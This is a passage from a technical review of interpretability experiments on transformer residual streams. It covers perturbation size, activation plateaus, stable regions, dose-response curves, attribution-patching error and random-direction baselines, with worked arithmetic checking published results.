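The large ratio at δ = 1 fits the derivation, and its size is plausible. In the earlier example with a norm of 20, the stretch caused an error of 0.53 degrees after one block and the rotation caused an error of 2.87 degrees, a ratio of 5.4. If loss rises with the square of the error, as KL divergence does for small changes, the rotation would do about 30 times as much damage as the stretch. The exact figure depends on how much each block adds to the residual stream.

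The ratio at δ = 20 means little because both perturbations have broken the model. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, and the rotated model's loss is already higher than that at δ = 10. At δ = 20, the rescaling can also change an activation's direction as well as its norm. If the norm is 15, the factor 1 − δ/‖x‖ is −1/3, which reverses the direction. Vardhan and Teja require δ to be smaller than the norm, but norms of 15 to 25 don't guarantee this at δ = 20. Shrinking the activation in several consecutive layers could cause the same problem at smaller δ.

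The same δ can also give a different ρ for different tokens in a sentence. Gahtan and colleagues report that the first token's norm in layer 9 is 42 times that of an ordinary token. A perturbation of length 5 in that layer is about a quarter of an ordinary token's norm but only about 0.6% of the first token's.

With δ = 5, Vardhan and Teja measured the distance between the perturbed and clean activations at later layers. It was 35.9 for rotation and 12.7 for rescaling at layer 15, and 123.8 and 38.9 at the final layer. Some of this growth occurs because the experiment perturbs the stream again in each of the eight layers. Eight unrelated perturbations of length 5 add up to about 5√8 ≈ 14. At layer 15, the distance for rescaling was close to 14, but the distance for rotation was 2.5 times as large. Activation norms that stay between 15 and 25 can grow by a factor of at most 1.7, so rotation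 errors grew faster than the activations up to layer 15.

The experimenters added nothing more after layer 15, and the two distances then grew by similar factors, 3.4 and 3.1, or about 17% and 15% per layer. Activation norms can grow that fast on their own. *Intrinsic Structure* gives per-layer norm growth of 8% in Gemma-2-2B, 11% in GPT-2 small and 33% in Qwen3-8B-Base. Without Pythia's norms in the last layers, the growth after layer 15 is not evidence that errors grow faster than activations.

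Dividing the rotation distance by the rescaling distance avoids this uncertainty because both runs share the same clean activations. The ratio is already 2.8 at layer 15 and reaches 3.2 at the final layer. If loss rises with the square of the distance, a ratio of 3.2 implies that rotation increases loss about ten times as much as rescaling does. The measured loss ratio at δ = 5 is only 5.4, but the loss from rotation has begun to level off by then. The difference in how far the errors spread is therefore large enough to explain the difference in loss.

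They also measured how much of the damage passes through the residual stream itself. They perturbed the activations as before but gave the blocks in layers 8 to 15 clean LayerNorm outputs, so those blocks computed what they would have in a clean run. This removed only 13.7% of the damage from rotation and 29.9% from rescaling, so the rest must have come from the altered stream passed to later layers.

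#### The reversal on grammar

Rescaling reduced accuracy on a subject–verb agreement test more than rotation did. The test used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 89.5% without perturbation. At δ = 5 it was 87.9% with rotation and 69.1% with rescaling, and at δ = 10 it was 77.1% with rotation and 56.0% with rescaling.

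Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Norm and depth had a correlation of 0.142, which accounts for 2% of the variation in norm. The correlation fell to 0.036 under random rescaling but only to 0.126 under rotation. But random rescaling would weaken any correlation that involves the norm, and their rotations preserve the norm by design.

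The random choice between stretching and shrinking is another possible explanation. The test compares the probabilities of two sentences, so stretching the activations in one and shrinking them in the other could change the result for reasons unrelated to grammar. Random rotations would tend to affect both sentences about equally. Reporting the results for stretching and shrinking separately could show whether this happened.

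#### The different result with RMSNorm

In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation did 32.7 times as much damage to loss as rescaling at δ = 2. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the ratio was 0.2, so rescaling did about five times as much damage. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization is the likely cause.

There is no mathematical reason to expect this. Multiplying the input by a positive number does not change the output of either kind of normalization, as the definitions in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) show. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* also found that direction matters more than magnitude in ten models that all use RMSNorm. Scrambling the direction of the stream in nearly all its dimensions, while roughly preserving its norm, produced a KL divergence of 2.846. Halving the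 same part of the stream produced 0.047, about 60 times less. Scrambling moves a vector by about √2 times its norm, while halving moves it by 0.5 times. But if KL divergence grows with the square of the length of the change, this difference in length accounts for only a factor of 8.

A difference in activation norms could explain the TinyLlama result. In the previous section's three-model comparison, norms in Pythia and GPT-J were 5 to 20 times those in Llama. If TinyLlama's activations have similarly small norms, a δ of 2 could equal or exceed them, and "shrinking" the activations would erase or reverse them. Repeating the test at equal ρ would show whether this is the cause.

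Norms may also explain why the ratios are higher in Pythia-1.4B, at 56.8 for δ = 2 and 24.4 for δ = 5. Its ratio at δ = 5 is close to the smaller model's 23.2 at δ = 2, as we would expect if the larger model's activations were about 2.5 times as long. Vardhan and Teja instead suggest that larger models may rely more on direction.

### Comparing layers and models

An experimenter who adds a vector at an early layer and again at a late one can keep either its length or its ρ equal across the two layers. If the vector is at right angles to both activations, equal ρ changes the next block's input by the same amount in each case, so it compares how sensitive the rest of the network is from each point on. Equal length shows what would happen if a component wrote the same amount into the stream at different depths.

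Hu and colleagues compared corrections of equal length at six of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, using 72 of the rewritten questions that the model got wrong. Each correction moved the activation towards its value under the original wording. For every question, the distance between the two activations was shortest at layer 40, and they used half that distance as the length of the correction at all six layers.

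| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

Activation norm usually grows with depth. If it does here, layer 40 received the largest correction relative to its activations but had the smallest gain, and comparing the layers at equal ρ would make the twentyfold rise in gain from layer 40 to layer 54 even steeper.

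The small fall in gains after layer 54 is a less secure result. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that later layers aren't simply easier to patch, but the gains are almost proportional to the length of the correction, so norm growth of about 5.6% per layer would be enough to produce the fall. At equal ρ, layer 56 might match or overtake layer 54.

Using the natural distance as the unit changes the numbers again. On the same 72 questions, moving the activation at layer 54 halfway to its original value raised the margin by 2.15, while moving it by the common length raised the margin by 0.465. By the same proportionality, the distance between the two versions of a prompt must be four to five times as long at layer 54 as at layer 40.

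Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measured ρ directly while steering models to answer in a different language. At each layer, Srivastav found a direction that separates two languages and moved the activation along it by α times the average gap between the languages. The same α gave very different values of ρ across layers and models. Many settings that switched the language had fairly small ρ, and output broke down more often at large ρ.

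Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and direction at every layer. In all 20, strong steering in late layers led to repetitive or otherwise broken text, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the network. Late layers may be more fragile, but larger ρ could also be the cause, since strong steering reached much larger ρ there in at least one model, Granite-4.1-8B. Comparing layers at equal ρ instead of equal α would separate the two explanations.

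Matching ρ also helps when comparing steering methods, because at equal α the results would partly reflect any difference in the vectors' lengths. Srivastav compared the language directions with contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference between contrasting examples. In Qwen 3.5-2B at matched ρ, the language directions switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 11.2% and 25.2% for contrastive activation addition.

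*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how perturbations can be mis-sized between models. Kazei added a "refusal direction" to make models decline questions they would otherwise answer wrongly. In Qwen3-1.7B, where the mean activation norm at the chosen layer was about 1,640, a dose of 0.9 times that norm raised the share of answers that opened with a refusal phrase from 10% to 97%. In Gemma 2 2B, the first doses turned out to be 6 to 25 times the activation's own scale. Adding a perpendicular vector six times as long as the activation turns it by 81 degrees, so little of the original remains after normalization.

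At one of these doses, 87% of Gemma's wrong answers became refusals. When Kazei repeated the test at 0.31 and 0.92 times the norm, the figure fell to 30% and 40%. Random directions of the same length produced refusals in 3% to 20% of cases.

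## Activation plateaus: how output change depends on perturbation size

When an experimenter perturbs an activation that a trained model produces on real text, the output often barely changes until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then it changes quickly. The region around the activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau. An experimenter who tests only one perturbation size can't tell whether it falls within the plateau or beyond it.

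### Rotating a real activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text. They perturbed the residual stream at the last token, just before the second layer, and measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. In the norm-preserving version, they rotated the activation from 0 to 180 degrees towards a random target drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

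They then repeated the experiment, starting the rotation from a random activation drawn from that same normal distribution. The KL divergence rose immediately, whereas from a real activation it had barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

A 40-degree rotation is a large perturbation that moves the activation by 2 sin(20°) ≈ 0.68 of its norm. A perturbation with ρ = 0.1 turns the activation by only about 6 degrees, a seventh of the way to the plateau's edge.

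A KL curve starts out flat even without a plateau, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved when that distance is small. But if it kept growing that way, its value at 40 degrees would already be about 23% of its value at 90 degrees. The random starting points are a better check, because they use the same measure and show no flat stretch. Heimersheim and Mendel also report that the contrast with random starting points appears in the L2 distance at a late layer, which doesn't have this squaring effect.

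*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines the plateau of an activation as the connected region around it whose outputs all lie within a distance r of the original output. A larger r therefore gives a plateau at least as wide. Every continuous network has plateaus in this sense, even an untrained one, so the interesting result is that real activations have wider plateaus than random activations do.

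Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but the KL response differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions, so some never reached the threshold and others crossed it at a tiny angle. They instead compared directions in pairs and set the threshold at half the maximum response of the weaker one. The crossing angle alone can't show that a plateau exists, because a straight line also reaches half its maximum somewhere.

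### Stable regions

If plateaus surround real activations, a path between two of them should leave one plateau and enter another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) followed such paths in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. For each pair of prompts, they took the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They measured how far this moved the last layer's output, as a fraction of the distance it moved when B replaced A completely.

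For one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly moved at first, jumped partway along the path, and then hardly moved again. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly along the path. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions where the output changes little, and that prompts with similar meanings share a region.

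The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models and steepened during training, though they stopped steepening earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't create plateaus.

The interpolation method can't account for jumps this steep. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either, although Janiak and colleagues argue that the interpolated vectors stay close to the original norm. The direction also turns twice as fast at that midpoint as at the ends. This would bend a straight line only slightly, raising its maximum slope from 1 to about 1.3, whereas some pairs had slopes above 10. At a slope of 10, the output would complete its change in a tenth of the path.

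The evidence for a link to meaning is weaker. When Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs by their steepest slope in Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, even if the texts had nothing else in common. One such pair was a line about selling furniture and a line about a character striking up a tune, both ending in "the". The pairs with slopes above 10 had different last tokens. After only one layer, the activation at the last position is probably still mostly that token's embedding, so two prompts with the same last token would have activations close together. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, and dividing by the total change hides how small that change was. Comparing pairs at equal ‖B − A‖ would show whether meaning has an effect beyond that of distance.

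"Mist" and "dust" are different tokens, so a shared last token can't explain every straight line. But Janiak and colleagues chose only three similar pairs by hand, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions and so distinguish even very similar prompts.

Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a network is linear. In a network whose hidden units are either on or off, the output is linear in the input as long as no unit switches. On a path between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP block changed sign while the output typically jumped once, so the jump can't be the effect of a single unit switching.

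Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations at constant norm rather than interpolating in a straight line, which may be why the results differ.

### How the layers build a plateau

Interpolation in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, gives a more detailed picture of where plateaus come from. The setup uses two prompts that are identical except for the last token. The interpolated activation turns gradually from one prompt's direction to the other's, and its norm changes linearly between the two, which avoids the short vectors in the middle. If x is the output for an interpolated activation, and A and B are now the outputs for the two original prompts, the relative distance is

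d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

The measure d is 0 when the output equals A and 1 when it equals B. An output at distance 1 from A and 9 from B has d = 0.1. The measure can hide some movement, because an output far from both A and B also has d close to 0.5.

Even within one model, not every path between real activations shows a plateau. Some pairs of prompts give a curve with two flat ends and a sharp boundary between them, while others give a nearly straight line.

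When there is a plateau, it develops gradually over layers. The curve is only slightly bent one layer after the interpolation, and each further layer flattens the ends and steepens the boundary. Interpolating later in the model leaves fewer layers to do this and gives a smoother curve. Early layers sharpen the boundary more than the same number of late layers, but all have the same kind of effect. Janiak and colleagues likewise found a smoother but still clear jump when they interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1.

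A weak effect in each layer can compound into a strong one, so no single layer needs a sharp threshold. Suppose every layer changes the relative distance from t to 3t² − 2t³, a gentle S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of 1.5. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. At the midpoint, the slopes multiply to 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 after six layers.

The plateaus disappear completely when the experimenter freezes the MLP blocks by replacing their output in each layer with its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way barely changes the curves, although attention could in principle produce plateaus, because a softmax weight stays near 0 while its score is far below the others.

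Normalization is not necessary either. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gives almost the same curves. However, it was first trained with LayerNorm, so other parts of the model may have taken over whatever LayerNorm contributed. A model trained without it from the start would be a stronger test.

The sensitivity of the MLP blocks changes along the path as this account predicts. A block's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the size of this matrix measures how strongly the block responds to small changes. The size peaks at the boundary between plateaus, where more hidden units also switch on or off per unit of distance. The peak gets narrower in deeper layers, which can happen even if those layers are no more selective. Earlier layers have already pushed most of the interpolated points away from the boundary, so fewer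 remain in the sensitive range.

### Competing explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiment to test a prediction about superposition. Features in superposition are not quite orthogonal, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features must suppress this interference, or errors would build up from layer to layer. A threshold could suppress it by blocking weak activations of a feature and passing on strong ones.

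Rough arithmetic shows why a threshold might tolerate a large random perturbation. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that about 100 of some 20,000 features are active in an activation. If those 100 are equally strong and nearly orthogonal, each has a length of 1/√100 = 0.1 of the activation norm. A 40-degree rotation adds a vector of length sin(40°) ≈ 0.64 of the norm in the new direction. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random vector of that length typically has a component of only 0.64/√768 ≈ 0.023 along any one inactive feature, less than a quarter of the length of an active feature. But across 20,000 features, the largest accidental component would be about four times the typical one, or 0.09, so thresholds could start to fail at around this angle.

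The close match with 40 degrees is partly luck, because the calculation assumes isotropic random directions, which had much less effect in the experiment than the covariance-matched ones. The calculation still shows that error correction could produce a plateau tens of degrees wide.

But the same results could occur without superposition. A good language model should make similar predictions for similar inputs, so training favours outputs that don't change much around real activations. Training has no such effect around activations that never occur in it. And if later layers read information along a limited number of directions, a random perturbation will barely affect any of them. This argument gives a reason for models to be robust but doesn't provide a mechanism. A linear readout that barely overlaps with the perturbation would give a shallow straight line, not a flat stretch followed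 by a steep rise, so the model still needs a nonlinear mechanism. The MLP experiments are consistent with one that doesn't involve features.

Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the contrast between real and random starting points may show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe two further possibilities. Plateaus could reflect learned robustness in general, with broad regions of activation space leading to the same output. Or real activations could lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers could move a slightly displaced activation back towards that surface.

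Existing tests do not separate these explanations well. The straight lines in untrained models are consistent with all of them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no comparable plateaus around activations assembled from SAE latents, which could mean that the latents aren't the model's real features or that the combinations were off the surface where real activations usually lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test error correction more directly by comparing feature directions with mixtures of them, which doesn't depend on what causes the plateaus.

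### Perturbations that fade and perturbations that grow

If layers correct small errors, a perturbation should shrink as it passes through them. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared later layers with those of an unperturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two runs rose back towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations.

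Neither measurement establishes this. Suppose an activation has norm 20 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 10. The cosine similarity between the original and perturbed activations is then 0.89. If later blocks add the same vectors to both runs until the original activation has norm 100, the similarity rises to 0.995, although the difference still has length 10. The component of the difference along the added vector can also shrink because later layers convert the difference into other directions, as they would if they were using its content. The length of the whole difference relative to the activation norm at each layer would be a better measure of fading.

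The added vectors did affect the model's answers. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence contained an "injected thought". Its accuracy peaked at 88%, with a vector of length 5 added at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. For vectors added at layers 11 to 20, accuracy was no better than chance.

Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure at later layers to fading and to the small number of layers left to process the signal. The size of the added vectors could also be responsible. They tested lengths up to 20, four times the best length at layer 2, but activation norms can grow by a larger factor, almost nine in the Llama model in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. The later additions may therefore have been smaller relative to the activations. Repeating the test at equal ρ would remove this possibility.

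Other perturbations grow through the layers of some models. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) tracked typing errors and similar input corruptions through several models. In some, the difference from the clean run peaked early and the layers absorbed it by the middle of the network. In others, it kept growing towards the output, and within a model family this pattern was stronger in larger models.

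This may be compatible with the finding that larger models have more sharply defined stable regions, although the two seem to conflict. A steeper S-shaped curve shrinks changes that stay inside the boundary and enlarges those that cross it. The typo rotations of 43 to 56 degrees in *Latent Undertow* are slightly beyond the 40-degree edge in GPT-2 small. If the edges in larger models lie at similar angles, typos would often cross them. Measuring how smaller input changes of various sizes spread through the same models would test this.

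### Dose-response curves

A plateau can hide the effect of a well-chosen intervention. Suppose an experimenter adds a concept vector at ρ = 0.1, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the model doesn't use the concept at that layer. If the plateau extends to ρ = 0.3 in that direction, the output would have stayed the same whether or not the model used the concept. The experimenter can avoid this error by measuring a dose-response curve over several sizes, for example rotations of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 degrees, which correspond to ρ of 0.09, 0.17, 0.35, 0.68, 1 and 1.41 at constant norm.

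If the outcome is KL divergence, it helps to plot its square root, which is proportional to the change in the logits when that change is small. A model without a plateau should then give a roughly straight line near zero, so any remaining flat stretch is not simply a result of KL divergence growing quadratically.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a way to choose the upper end of the range. The experimenter first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance by concentrating on a few tokens or no longer depending on the prompt. Below that limit, they choose the strength where the concept is most strongly present, provided the loss has not risen by more than a set amount. For sizing experiments, the whole curve up to the limit is useful, not only the best point.

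Detection also has a lower limit. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked models to identify which of the sentences in a prompt had noisy activations. They could at higher noise levels but not at the lowest. An experiment using only the lowest levels would have missed this ability.

Some dose-response curves are close to straight. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral foundations, such as care and authority. Linear fits to all five curves had an R² of at least 0.90, so the paper summarizes each curve by its slope.

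However, an R² of 0.90 doesn't rule out a threshold. If a response is zero for the first 30% of the dose range and then rises linearly, a single straight line fitted to evenly spaced doses starting from zero still has an R² of about 0.94. A low slope is also ambiguous. In the main version of the steering experiment, the slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care, which could mean that authority has a smaller effect at every dose or that its effect starts at a higher dose.

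The results from Hu and colleagues in the previous section are a stronger example, since the gain in margin was almost proportional to the distance covered. A linear response was more likely in their experiment because they intervened after layer 54 of 64, where few layers remained to create a plateau, and because both activations came from versions of the same question.

### Gradients and finite perturbations

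Attribution patching avoids running the model separately for every component. It computes the gradient of an output score M at the original activation and multiplies it by the displacement:

estimated effect = ∇M(x) · Δ

One backward pass gives estimates for all components. The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate as at the original activation. The method fails if M is the KL divergence from the original output, because that divergence has its minimum at the original activation, so its gradient there is zero and the estimate is zero for every perturbation. Attribution patching needs a score such as the loss or the logit difference, which usually has a nonzero gradient there.

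Even with such a score, the gradient can miss a threshold. Suppose M follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))), where t is the fraction of the displacement applied. M stays near 0 at first, rises steeply around t = 0.5 and ends near 1.

| Estimate | Predicted change in M |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.0009 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | 0.010 |
| Average of ten gradients spread evenly along the path | 0.998 |
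| Actual change | 0.9999 |

The gradient at the starting point underestimates the effect by a factor of about 1,100. Adding the curvature still leaves the estimate a hundred times too small, because almost all the change happens far from that point. Sampling gradients along the path works well here because ten samples are enough to capture the rise, but a much steeper jump could fall between two samples and be missed.

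*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes how this can happen in attention. A small attention weight *a* becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/*a*). For a weight of 0.01, a rise of about 4.6 brings the weight to 0.50, while the gradient at the start predicts a weight of only 0.06. The paper finds that this matters less for ordinary patching of a whole state than for interventions along learned directions. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

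#### Where the gradient works

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that gradients predict the effect of moderate perturbations in GPT-2 well. They added isotropic random vectors to MLP outputs and compared the change in loss with the gradient's prediction. A perturbation's length predicted its effect poorly, and perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The gradient's prediction generally correlated with the effect more strongly than length did, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations.

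This is compatible with plateaus. A late perturbation passes through fewer layers, so its effect grows more linearly with its size, and a small one doesn't reach the edge of the plateau. Olmo and colleagues also measured rank correlation, which measures only whether perturbations with larger predicted effects have larger real ones. A gradient could rank every perturbation correctly and still underestimate all the effects tenfold. They acknowledge that real activations may lie in regions so flat that the local gradient is of little use for predicting the effects of larger perturbations.

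Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Four of the five largest errors came from tests of factual recall. In the indirect object identification task, where the corruption swaps a name, errors were between 15% and 22%.

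Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. An experimenter therefore can't judge whether a gradient is reliable from the patched neuron's activation function alone.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding half the curvature of M along the displacement, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the easiest case, a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In Pythia-410M on the name-swapping task, it increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the displacement was too large for an expansion around the starting point to be accurate. Splitting the path into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

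They also use the curvature to flag unreliable estimates. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the gradient estimate and treat values above 0.3 as a sign of a problem. In the example with the S-shaped curve, this ratio would be 10, which would correctly flag the estimate even though the correction would still be far too small.

Sampling along the path doesn't always solve the problem. In exact arithmetic, integrating the gradient along the whole path must give the true effect. But when Hu and colleagues tried sampling on the rewritten questions in Qwen3-32B, it removed only about 26% of the single gradient's error. Finer steps changed the result very little, so the remaining error probably comes from the numerical computation, such as rounding, rather than from a threshold between the samples.

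The gradient can also get the sign wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.089). The gradient predicted that changing direction words would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the patching effect was negative.

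A gradient is therefore most useful for screening many small interventions, such as patches to single attention heads or neurons, particularly in late layers. It is least reliable for large rotations of the whole residual stream in an early layer, the setting of most plateau experiments. Even for screening, it helps to measure some components exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. Measuring a small sample exactly and shifting the other estimates by the sample's median error reduced the average error by up to 26%, compared with using the same computation to check only the largest estimates.

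## Random directions compared with directions between real activations

As an activation moves away from its original value, the model's output changes sooner in some directions than in others, and researchers have used this to look for directions that matter to the model's computation. They call a direction sensitive if moving an activation along it changes the output more than moving the same distance in a random direction. But there are several ways to draw a random direction, and the result of the comparison depends on which one is used. In 2024, a better random baseline weakened two findings about GPT-2 small, one about directions between real activations and one about the errors of sparse autoencoders.

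### Towards another real activation

Heimersheim and Mendel ran a second experiment with the same setup as the one on plateaus. They moved a real activation towards either the activation from another piece of web text or a covariance-matched random vector, drawn as before. In every example, KL divergence rose at a shorter distance and a smaller angle when the target was a real activation than when it was random. The angle at which KL divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of target reasonably well, though less cleanly than the individual curves suggested.

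They explained the result with superposition. If each activation contains about a hundred active features, the difference between two activations contains a couple of hundred, about half of them with a negative sign. A random vector of the same length is spread over thousands of features. Moving toward a real activation therefore changes each feature involved by more, so those features reach their thresholds sooner.

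By this reasoning, mixing a random target into a real one should make the model less sensitive to the resulting direction. Heimersheim and Mendel mixed one real target with two random ones in various proportions and found that the model was most sensitive to the pure real target. They point out that this tests only two of the directions in a 768-dimensional space.

### SAE errors and isotropic noise

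In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. A control replaced each activation with a point the same distance away as its reconstruction, but in a uniformly random direction. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, which is why Gurnee called the errors pathological.

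Gurnee ruled out two simple causes. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but shortening x by the same amount without changing its direction produced almost no KL divergence, as expected from the normalization step. Reconstruction errors at neighbouring tokens might also reinforce one another, whereas the random errors were independent. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random error.

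Gurnee also listed the random baseline itself as a possible explanation. Suppose activations vary in only half the dimensions and the model ignores the rest. An isotropic vector then has half its squared length in dimensions the model ignores. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so the random vector raises it half as much as an error of equal length that lies entirely in the dimensions the model uses. For this to explain the whole gap, GPT-2 small would have to respond to only about 350 of its 768 dimensions in the layer with the smallest gap and about 170 in the layer with the largest.

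Such a sharp division is unlikely. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families need 70% to 90% of their dimensions for later computation. That would explain a ratio of at most 1.4. A larger ratio would also require the model to be much more sensitive to some of the dimensions it uses than to others.

A commenter on Gurnee's post argued that the result might count in favour of SAEs. The commenter reasoned that if an SAE has learned the right feature directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error falls on a few real features and can push them across their thresholds. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then almost always do more damage than random points, but for single tokens they didn't. When each reconstruction was compared with 500 random points, many did about average damage and many others did far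 more.

### Five kinds of direction

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) revisited both findings in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using a common set of directions. They replaced each activation x at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small with x + αd, where d has length 1. They did this at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens, and averaged the KL divergence. The perturbation length α ranged from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are 81.59 apart on average.

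In the table, r is a real activation from another token and c is a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations.

| Direction | Formula, before scaling to length 1 | Subtracts x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | u, uniform on the sphere | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | c − x | Yes |
| Real difference | r − x | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | No |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |

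Gurnee had used the first direction as a baseline, and Heimersheim and Mendel had compared the second with the third. The two mixtures were new. Lee and Heimersheim chose differences of two activations because, if activations are sums of feature directions plus a constant, subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and leaves a combination of features.

On average, real differences changed the output more than real mixtures did, and covariance-matched differences changed it more than covariance-matched mixtures did.

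### What a difference direction removes

Moving a fraction t of the way from x to another activation r gives

x + t(r − x) = (1 − t)x + t r

so the original activation shrinks as the new one comes in. If r is 81.59 away, a perturbation of length 41 removes half of x, and one of length 81.59 replaces it completely. Along a mixture, the result is x + t(r₁ − r₂), which contains all of x at any t.

The next normalization step reduces this contrast but doesn't remove it. Suppose activations have equal length and are unrelated after subtracting the dataset mean. At half the typical distance, the cosine between the perturbed and original activations, measured from that mean, is 0.71 along a difference and 0.82 along a mixture. At the full distance, the cosines are 0 and 0.58, respectively.

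Rotating at constant norm doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example with a shared mean of length 80 and individual parts of length 60, two activations are 50 degrees apart. Rotating x halfway towards r, by 25 degrees, gives 0.55x + 0.55r. Rotating x by the same angle towards a mixture at right angles to it leaves 0.91x. Heimersheim and Mendel did not subtract the dataset mean, so their rotations towards other activations probably also removed more of x than rotations by the same angle towards directions at right angles to x would have.

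An earlier experiment isolates the effect of removing content. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey took active SAE latents in a four-layer transformer and either set them to zero or doubled them. For a latent of strength a and direction f, zeroing changes the residual stream by −af and doubling changes it by +af. These changes have the same length and lie along the same line, so neither size nor the spread of activations can explain any difference in their effects. Zeroing a latent did much more damage than doubling it, and Lee and Heimersheim suggest that their difference directions have large effects for a related reason.

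The effect is less clear earlier in the network. In a longer forum version of the paper, Lee reports that at layer 2, differences also produced more KL divergence than mixtures but moved the last layer's activations only slightly further.

### How the mixtures changed the first result

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original finding that real differences change the output more than covariance-matched differences. But real mixtures had almost the same effect as covariance-matched mixtures. If real activations supplied especially sensitive directions, the real mixtures should also have had a larger effect. They conclude that subtracting x probably influenced the first result.

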